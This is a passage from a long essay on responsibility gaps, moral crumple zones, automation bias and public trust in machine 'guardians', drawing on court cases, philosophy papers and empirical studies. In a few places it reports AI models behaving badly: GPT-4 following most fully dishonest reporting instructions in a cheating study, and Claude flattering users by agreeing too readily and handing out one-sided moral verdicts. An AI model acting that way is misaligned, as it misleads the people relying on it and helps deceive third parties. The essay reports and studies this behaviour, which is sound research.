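In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl, Annie Woodland, suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex. The council that ran her school had hired a contractor, who supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The council argued that its only duty was to choose a competent contractor. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court rejected that argument and ruled that the council would have to pay if the people at the pool had been negligent, even though its own staff had done nothing wrong. A judge later found negligence, so the council was liable.

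The case involves three different things that people call responsibility. The council had a duty to protect the girl, even after it paid someone else to watch her. The people who should have noticed her in time were to blame. The council also had to answer to her family by explaining what had happened and compensating them.

Some pools now have cameras with software that recognises a drowning swimmer and raises the alarm. If a council used one instead of a lifeguard, the software would take over the task of watching, but the duty would stay with the council, because only someone who can understand a duty and be reproached for neglecting it can have one. The council could not tell parents that the camera was responsible for their children's safety. The watchbird manufacturers at least pass their responsibility to a government, which can bear it. Blame is harder to assign when the software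 misses a drowning child. A lifeguard who missed her may have been chatting, but perhaps everyone who built, bought and maintained the software did their work properly.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that someone can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had this knowledge and control. If the machine does what the manual describes, the operator knows what to expect and is responsible for the result. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is responsible.

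A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement, because its behaviour then depends on where people use it and what happens there. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents could not have expected it to. The manufacturer cannot remove such errors either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

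Matthias also explains why human supervision often cannot fill the gap. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells where there is no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Other machines, such as the controller of a large group of lifts, handle too many things too quickly for a person to follow. Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines, so some harms will occur that nobody had enough control over to deserve the blame.

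Matthias shows that people often cannot foresee a particular error, but they can still be at fault for it. A driver who sets off with worn brakes is at fault if they fail, even though he did not know at which junction it would happen. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it gives no guarantee against errors, but people can know that a risk is too high without one. In his example of a cancer program, the makers deliberately made it more likely to alarm a healthy patient than to miss a sick one, and he excuses them because this was the best they could do. They may be blameless, but if so, it is because they made a good decision, which means that they had some control.

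### Blaming the nearest person

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, warns that when a machine hurts someone, people may want to see someone punished even though nobody is a fit subject for punishment. He thinks this "retribution gap" is much harder to close than a gap in legal liability. An insurance fund can compensate the victim of an accident that was nobody's fault, but it cannot meet the demand for punishment.

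*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies by trying to undermine the intuitions behind the wish to punish. Even if the argument succeeds, many people will keep those intuitions, and Danaher's worry is partly about what they will do. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that this is an old dispute about how much resentment and similar attitudes matter to responsibility. Someone who cares mainly about preventing the next accident will find it easier to accept that no one is to blame.

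People sometimes blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person instead absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But managers had known for weeks that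 a pipe kept clogging and had not shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The presidential commission recognised these wider problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, and her other American case shows that a person in the crumple zone may deserve some of the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone instead of the road. They also found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty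 to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been careless, but her job was to watch a machine that rarely required her to intervene, and few people can stay attentive to that for hours.

### Did the people in charge choose the risk?

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, traces responsibility to human beings because no machine starts work or acquires a purpose without one. His example is a fully automated car factory in which a person only presses a button. If the factory builds the car it was designed to build, that person is responsible for it. If the robots find that a part is missing and improvise a different car, Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person responsible for everything that follows. Blame therefore also depends on what the person could have known, as in Matthias's test.

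A better reply is to start with the people who knew most. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of managers who put a car on public roads although they know they cannot predict its behaviour well enough. Even if nobody foresaw the particular crash, the managers can be blamed because they knew the kind of risk they were taking with other people's lives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about blaming the engineers, who usually have less say in the decision.

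They also argue that there are at least four gaps and that Matthias identified only one, the gap in culpability, or blame. A second arises when people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis. A third, similar gap arises between citizens and public agencies if the real choices have moved to programmers and private contractors whom no one can question. The fourth arises when engineers and managers do not see preventing harm as their duty, or lack the skill or nerve to do it.

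A large bureaucracy can produce all of these gaps without a machine that learns, because each official contributes a little to a decision and can honestly say that someone else made it.

The gaps need different remedies. A compensation fund helps the victim but gives the manufacturer little reason to be careful. Software that can explain its output helps the doctor, but an explanation that only a few experts can understand, months after an accident, would not have helped anyone prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose a condition called "tracing". For every important action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use should understand what the machine can and cannot do, and know that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. This answers Matthias quite well, since an organisation can often prevent the ignorance that would otherwise excuse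 everybody.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, are more relaxed about gaps in blame. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think people can accept the same of robots if the risk is as low as technology allows and does not fall unfairly on anyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that this standard lets engineers decide how safe is safe enough. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying entirely on doctors' opinions of other doctors. A community with a machine guardian likewise has an interest in how many mistakes the guardian makes and who suffers from them, and engineers have no special authority to decide what is acceptable.

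### When a gap in blame is welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He calls a choice tragic when obligations conflict and every option leaves one of them unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may choose for excellent reasons and still feel that she has failed the patient who died. She could persuade herself that there was no real conflict, which would be comfortable but false. She could accept the burden, including the guilt and perhaps other people's anger. Or she could pass the choice to someone else, who would suffer in her place, much as Facebook's moderators look at horrible material so that other users do not have to.

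As far as anyone can tell, a machine could make the decision without suffering from it. Danaher thinks delegating it would relieve the doctor only if people then accepted that nobody was responsible for the choice. He limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not reduce a person's responsibility for it. Hospital managers who let a machine divide a budget between treatments are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that delegating can be entirely right, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. He adds that nobody deserves blame for the outcome of a truly tragic choice in the first place.

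If that is so, people could stop blaming doctors without any software. Danaher would say that they find this too hard, and he hopes that machines will break the habit. But the comparison with the arbitrator also shows what a machine might lack, since an arbitrator can give reasons, and the farmers can complain if he took a bribe. Danaher sometimes prefers an opaque machine, because one that sets out the trade-off puts the burden back on the people who chose it. That opacity is bad for the family of the patient who died. Danaher's argument supports blaming no one in such cases, but the family can still reasonably ask why she did not get the ventilator, and the hospital should be able to tell them.

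It also gives organisations a reason to call a choice tragic when getting it right was only expensive. Danaher accepts this danger. He wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and insurance funds for people the machine unexpectedly harms.

### Cheating through a machine

Danaher has in mind people who delegate to escape undeserved guilt, but people might also delegate to escape guilt they would deserve. The behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and colleagues examined this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for higher reported numbers. Some reported the result themselves, and others instructed a machine to report it.

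| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported it themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose whether to train it on data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
| They set its goal on a seven-point scale from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

People cheated more when they did not have to state the lie explicitly. The scale may exaggerate the effect, because a setting labelled "maximize profit" can seem to have the experimenters' approval, and participants who chose a point in the middle may have seen it as a compromise. Even so, when people had to write out each false number for a machine, a quarter were willing to, compared with one in 20 who would lie in person.

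The researchers also compared how human agents and GPT-4 responded to the instructions. Human agents, who could earn a bonus for doing as the instructions intended, complied with 42 per cent of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Newer models may refuse more often, but that would not change the finding that many people turned down money rather than cheat on someone else's behalf.

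These percentages do not carry over to protective decisions. The participants knew the true number, gained from misreporting it, and hurt nobody except whoever was paying. An official who uses a risk score usually does not know the truth, gains no money from an error, and could seriously harm a family. But the effect of vague goals may well carry over. A manager who would never order staff to question 900 harmless people might set a detector to miss fewer attackers, and the same number could be questioned without anyone having asked for it. The refusals matter too, because an organisation that replaces staff with software may lose the people who would have refused a shameful order.

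### A score for neglect

In August 2016 the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone phones to report that a child is being neglected, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool draws on county records about the family, such as earlier reports and time in jail, and gives a score from 1 to 20. If the score is high enough, the county investigates by default, though a supervisor can override this.

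The score estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. It doesn't directly predict harm to the child, so a family could score highly because officials have tended to take children from families like it. The developers found that children with high scores also went to hospital with injuries more often, which suggests that the score reflects some real danger. The county's director of human services has defended the tool by arguing that nobody should have to make thousands of such decisions a year with very imperfect information.

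The county kept the duty to protect these children and gave the tool only part of the work. It is harder to establish whether the call workers were still making decisions or only passing on the score. The computer scientists Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova tested this in a 2020 study. For a time, a technical fault had caused some of the model's inputs to be miscalculated, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

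The workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after it arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did better than experiments on automation bias would suggest, probably because they had heard the caller's account and could look up many of the same records. However, a "wrong" score here is one that the model should not have produced, so the study does not show that workers knew which children were in danger. They also followed some of the wrong scores.

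Later evaluations had mixed results. A 2019 evaluation, which the county commissioned from Stanford researchers, found that workers using the tool became modestly better at identifying children who turned out to need help, though part of the improvement faded. The gap between the rates at which the county opened cases for black and white children narrowed. Workers did not become more consistent with one another, although consistency is a common argument for using a score.

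In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Under the tool alone, black children would have been investigated at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, compared with a difference of 9 points in the workers' actual decisions. County officials called this research hypothetical and said workers could always override the tool. That is a fair defence of how the county used it, but the comparison is directly relevant to anyone who wants to save money on call workers. In interviews for a related study, workers said they knew little about how the tool calculated its scores, and some felt pressure not to disagree with it too often.

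The county was less accountable to families. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that parents and their lawyers could not find out a family's score. A mother who suspects that an old record or a data error prompted an investigator's visit therefore has no way to check. Even if the score decides only whether an investigator visits, and investigators and judges have to rely on other evidence, the visit is frightening because the investigator may recommend taking her child away.

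### What must a human check include?

Many organisations say that a person makes the final decision. Whether that person is responsible for it depends on what they could have done. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) gives conditions for a decision to be someone's own, including adequate information, real options and freedom from outside pressure. A person reviewing a machine's decision also needs enough time to consider it.

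In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report's account of the system. If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors cannot have judged those claims, but they can still be blamed for signing as if they had, and the managers can be blamed for setting up the process.

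A reviewer needs information besides the machine's own output. The operators at Three Mile Island had time to think, but their instrument readings were misleading, so they had much less control over the reactor than it seemed. Call workers in Allegheny County could compare the score with what the caller had told them. A reviewer who sees only a score of 19 can only agree with it or guess. She also needs to know how often such scores are wrong so that she can judge how much evidence it should take to override one.

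It is easier to give staff formal authority to overrule a machine than to make that authority effective. The staff who cancelled the alert about Taki Allen's crisp packet could not stop the principal from calling the police. European data protection regulators have advised that human involvement in an automated decision counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome. But a worker who has both may still be afraid to use them. If she overrides a high score and the child dies, her name may be in the newspapers. If she follows the score and an investigator upsets a harmless family, probably nobody outside the family will hear of it. An employer who wants her judgement has to protect her when she reasonably overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise she has good reason to agree with the machine every time, and the employer has made her a moral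 crumple zone.

Some machine guardians act too fast for any such check. Nobody could review a watchbird's decision in the second before Dinelli fires, and a person stationed at a switch to do so would only be there to take the blame. People then have to decide in advance, as Brownsword suggests, what the machine may do. They have the time and information that a person at the switch would lack, so they should put their names to the decision before the machine starts work.

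## How far do people trust machine guardians?

People use the word "trust" for three different attitudes: believing that a machine is accurate, relying on it at a particular moment, and accepting that it has the right to decide. A driver may rely on his satnav even though he suspects it is often wrong, because a lorry is close behind him and he has no time to look at a map. He would still be furious if the law obliged him to follow it, because he does not accept its right to decide.

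Researchers usually measure belief by asking people to rate a machine, reliance by watching what they do, and acceptance by asking who ought to make a decision. Studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things. A person who reviews a machine guardian's decisions is a poor safeguard if she relies on it too readily, whatever she says about it in a questionnaire. People may also rely on a machine every day without agreeing that it should make decisions about their lives.

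### Following a robot out of a building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on reliance. It took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology and tested whether people would follow a rescue robot in a fire after seeing it make mistakes. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. They did not know what the study was about, or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. With some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in circles before reaching the right one, while with others it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

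After the volunteers shut the door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Anyone who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteers had come in through.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The other 16 people took part in smaller trials of different failures. Of the 42 people in total, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). In one of the smaller trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not go back the way they had come.

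These results are a little less alarming than they sound. The corridor to the marked exit was full of smoke, which it is sensible to avoid in a fire, so some people might have gone where the robot pointed anyway. A robot that is bad at finding a conference room might still have the fire exits stored correctly, and most participants said afterwards that they thought it knew more than they did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The students may have realised that they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. The dark room is better evidence of misplaced reliance, but only a few people saw it.

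A later series of experiments avoids the difficulty about smoke. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm and had a robot lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit. They ran 112 people through various versions and report that about 95 per cent followed the robot. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail about one version, in which 12 of 14 people followed. It describes alarms but no smoke, and both exits had signs. However, the robot had led everyone to the right room beforehand, so that version does not test the most surprising part of the 2016 result, that people ignore a failure they have just seen.

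In earlier computer simulations with no realistic emergency, participants stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. In one simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the robot regained their trust if it apologized while asking them to follow it again, but not if it apologized immediately after the mistake. People who followed the apologetic robot had no evidence that it had become a better guide. However, people can behave similarly in virtual and physical evacuations. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that participants in a virtual-reality version of a robot-guided evacuation chose exits and rated their trust in the robot much as people had in the physical building.

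People often stay put when a fire alarm sounds, or walk past a nearby emergency exit to reach the door they know, which is why the researchers wanted evacuation robots. Following a robot is a problem only when the robot is wrong and the person could have noticed, so these robots shouldn't make people more suspicious in general.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call this problem automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots flew a simulator in which an automatic system falsely reported an engine fire. The other instruments showed that the engine was normal, but the pilots who received the warning shut it down. Most of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. This makes human oversight less reliable, because a reviewer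 who misremembers the evidence will honestly report that she checked it.

Medical studies find a smaller but similar effect. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the research in 2012 and estimated that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. In the studies that recorded changes of mind, clinicians switched from a correct decision to the software's incorrect one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

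The effect can be much larger when the judgement is hard. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
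| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists went wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. (Mammograms whose suggestions were right may have been easier in other ways, so the whole difference need not be due to the advice.)

Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They argue that automation bias depends on people's expertise, their knowledge of AI and how hard an answer is to verify, as well as on excessive trust and inattention. They also found that when software explains its advice, a technical or misleading explanation can make people less critical of the advice. This is especially true of less experienced staff, who may take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is sound. Many designers hope explanations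 will have the opposite effect.

The effort of checking is probably the most important of these factors for a machine guardian. The call workers in Allegheny County could compare their tool's scores with other evidence, but participants in an experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, had no chance to check. They briefly saw pictures of targets marked as enemies or allies, and had to decide whether to fire a missile at one of the targets from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their choice at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, according to UC Merced's summary, *Study*. Their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final ones about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Robots that looked human had only slightly more influence than box-like ones.

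Changing one's mind in this situation makes some sense, because a person who glimpsed a symbol for less than a second could benefit from a second opinion. A human colleague who disagreed might have had a similar effect. But the researchers had told participants that the machine could be wrong, and participants still let it reverse a decision to kill or spare someone without knowing anything about its record. Users would need to know a machine guardian's record before they could rely on it to the right extent.

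### Who should make a moral decision?

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray examined whether people think machines should make moral decisions at all, which experiments on reliance don't test. In the nine studies of their 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, they described decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. Participants generally preferred that a human make them. This preference held even when the machine's decision turned out well, so fear of errors alone doesn't explain it.

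Bigman and Gray found that participants objected to machines making moral decisions partly because they thought a machine could neither fully think nor feel. In Sheckley's story, Macintyre recommends the watchbird for that same lack of feeling, because a guardian that has no emotions can't be bribed. Both reactions are reasonable. A judge without emotions couldn't be swayed by a bribe or a grudge, but she might also overlook what a prison sentence would do to the prisoner's children.

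The researchers then tried to make the machine more acceptable by limiting it to advising a human, describing it as more capable of feeling, or describing it as more expert. Each change helped somewhat, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. However, participants were judging short descriptions and knew little about the machine or the human who would replace it.

Later work suggests that it matters who that human is. In 2021 Bigman and other colleagues published four studies, with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore, about who should decide which patients get treatment first. People became more willing to let an algorithm decide after the researchers reminded them of racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes. They were evidently now comparing the algorithm with a doctor who might be prejudiced, rather than with an ideal one. The algorithm would not necessarily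 be fairer, as the dispute over reoffending scores shows.

A 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, fits both findings. People tend to prefer AI to a human when they think the AI is more capable and don't think the decision has to take account of them as individuals. Otherwise they tend to prefer the human. Detecting a forged banknote meets both conditions, but deciding whether a mother may keep her child fails the second, however accurate the software is, because she wants someone to consider her own case.

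### Advice about right and wrong

Moral advice should be one of the least objectionable uses of a machine because the person still makes the decision, but it can be influential. In a 2023 study, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They showed one of these answers to American participants who were considering a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless someone diverted it towards one person or, in another version, pushed a stranger in front of it.

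Participants tended to move towards whichever answer they had read, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without reading it. People who don't notice that advice has changed their minds cannot easily guard against its influence, and they will sincerely say in surveys that they make their own moral decisions.

ChatGPT has changed a great deal since that study, and current models may be more consistent. Consistency would not remove their influence and might increase it, since everyone would then receive the same advice. In a 2025 follow-up, the same three researchers found that people followed advice as readily when it came without reasons as when it came with them, including when they believed a human moral adviser had written it. Krügel and his colleagues suspect that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma.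 If so, the main difference a chatbot makes is that people can get advice at any hour.

People also think well of the advice machines give. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o to 50 dilemmas from readers of the *New York Times* ethics column as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than those of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. An earlier study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found that people who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those written by humans. These ratings measure how good an answer seems to readers, not whether it is right, and a fluent, careful tone probably raises them.

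Opinions change when people judge the adviser instead of the text. In four studies with 2,604 participants, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Participants especially distrusted advisers, human or artificial, who gave utilitarian advice, which favours doing the most good overall even if it means sacrificing someone. They also expected AI to be more utilitarian than people. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human one.

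That expectation about a guardian is sensible. A person who agrees with a single decision has learned little about the principle behind it, and a guardian willing to sacrifice a few people for the many might one day sacrifice that person. The studies are therefore more consistent than they first appear, because people can admire an answer and act on it without wanting its author to have authority over them.

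### Would people let AI govern?

Some surveys have found surprisingly strong support for replacing politicians with machines. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about cutting the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to respondents' data. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 59 per cent in Italy, while 69 per cent of British respondents opposed the idea. In China 75 per cent supported it, and in the United States 60 per cent opposed it.

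The wording makes these figures hard to interpret. The question describes a parliament with fewer politicians, which many people would welcome regardless of what replaced them. It omits who would program the AI and how voters could remove it. Respondents may have been expressing their opinion of their current politicians. A similar comparison with human decision-makers could explain why Bigman's participants became more willing to accept an algorithm after thinking about unequal treatment.

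The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, has run a repeated international survey called Global Dialogues since 2024. It has asked people whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and how far they trust various people and institutions to act in their interest. In the 2025 rounds, respondents tended to trust their AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. They trusted the companies that make the chatbots less than the chatbots themselves. This combination is unstable because a company can change its chatbot's behaviour overnight. The survey also samples people online, who probably use chatbots more than the general population does, and trusting a chatbot to act in one's interest does not imply wanting it to pass laws.

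Questions about particular tasks are more informative. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About 70 per cent accepted at least a small role in searching for financial crimes, and 61 per cent in identifying suspects in a crime. Far fewer accepted a role in governing the country, and 73 per cent wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The respondents were thus fairly comfortable with a machine that helps to find wrongdoers, but much less comfortable with one that helps to decide how people should live.

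Trust in AI more generally also varies by country. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. People in Lagos and London could therefore respond very differently to a proposal for the same machine guardian.

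### Users who ask Claude for permission

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do with a real machine, rather than what they say in surveys about imaginary ones. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and Claude models classified the conversations so that no person had to read them.

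The study defines "disempowerment" as moving people towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what somebody's values are, the study mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. A conversation is rated severe for value judgements, for example, if the user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI.

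Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, usually because Claude agreed too enthusiastically with what the user already thought. It occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

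The study separately recorded whether users treated Claude as an authority. Severe cases, such as a user writing that he submits completely to the AI's wisdom, occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations, well below the rate of severe personal vulnerability, which was about one in 300. Most often the user treated Claude as an expert or mentor. Others called it "Master", asked permission for everyday decisions, or told it that it knew better than they did. A smaller group addressed it as a parent or partner, with names such as "Daddy" and "Mommy", and came close to using Sheckley's figure of speech, the "electronic father", literally.

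The conversations included creative role play, so some of these users were probably playing. The classifier also picked up users who had made Claude call *them* "Master". These mistakes would make the rate too high. But the study examined each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who asked one small question a day for a year and did whatever Claude suggested.

Users also asked Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a boyfriend was manipulative, whether they had been wrong in a quarrel, or whether to leave. They seldom asked about sacrificing strangers, the kind of dilemma used in Krügel's experiments. In the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely argued with it. Claude had heard only one side of each quarrel, and a friend in that position might have said so.

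The clearest signs of harm came from people who reported back to Claude. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found evidence of actions like these in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. They think these figures are probably a minimum, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Evidence of harm was more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it, though a correlation cannot show that deference caused the harm.

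Anthropic, which was involved in the study, has an interest in low numbers, but it also has access to the conversations, and the study contains much that is unflattering to its product. A model that flatters users may also fail to recognise flattery when it classifies transcripts. The authors compared Claude's ratings with human ones and found that over 95 per cent were within one level, but this is a lenient test because there are only four levels, from none to severe. They warn against treating their rates as precise, and other companies' assistants may well have different rates.

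In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval was lower when users showed that they had acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to approve. A company that trained its assistant just to please people might therefore teach it to act as an authority, although Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for something closer to the opposite. The researchers also tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much.

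The proportion of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The authors could not tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or only in which users leave ratings.

### Objecting to machine authority and deferring to it

Most people in Bigman and Gray's studies disliked machines making moral decisions, while only a tiny fraction of Claude's conversations show anyone submitting to a machine. These two groups may hardly overlap, which would explain part of the conflict between surveys and behaviour. But it cannot explain automation bias, which affects ordinary professionals, or the 80 per cent of Krügel's participants who denied that advice had influenced them.

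People also judge machine authority more harshly in general than in particular cases. In a 2020 study by Theo Araujo and colleagues, 958 Dutch participants were concerned about the risks of automated decisions for society, yet they often rated specific decisions by AI at least as highly as those of human experts. Someone who opposes rule by machines may not recognize it in the sort of small matters that worried Tocqueville, such as a suggested reply to his sister or a score on a screen.

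Checking a machine's output also takes effort, and people often skip it without deciding that the machine deserves their trust. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, but about two-thirds of employees who used it at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues distinguish passive over-reliance, which comes from overconfidence, apathy or weariness, from forced over-reliance, in which people must use a system to get something they need. A benefits claimant who has to apply through a chatbot is an example of forced over-reliance. His use of the chatbot doesn't show whether he accepts its authority, but an official could easily count him as a satisfied user.

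Social habits play a part too. In an experiment at university dormitories, a robot asked people to let it through a locked door. Fifteen participants, alone or in groups, thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them helped it anyway. They are unlikely to have believed that it was safe or had a right to enter. Refusing a direct request is awkward, even when it comes from a machine, and people answering a questionnaire about trust don't face that awkwardness.

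Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects people who rely on AI to come to accept it as a guardian. He argues that once AI makes better decisions than people do, it will seem illogical for them to decide for themselves and get worse results. Humanity would then live under something like a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian manages the affairs of an adult who cannot manage them alone. Krook fears this outcome even though he assumes that the AI would act in people's interests.

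He offers an argument rather than evidence, and Bigman and Gray's results count against part of it, since their participants objected to machine decisions even when the outcomes were good. People also keep making choices that an expert could make better, such as whom to marry. But a machine can end up deciding even if nobody accepts its right to decide. Bigman and Gray found that limiting a machine to advice makes it more acceptable, while research on automation bias shows that people often simply follow the advice. A government could therefore introduce a machine guardian as an adviser, with public approval, and give the staff who use it too little time or information to disagree with it.

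## Could a machine guardian's power be limited or withdrawn?

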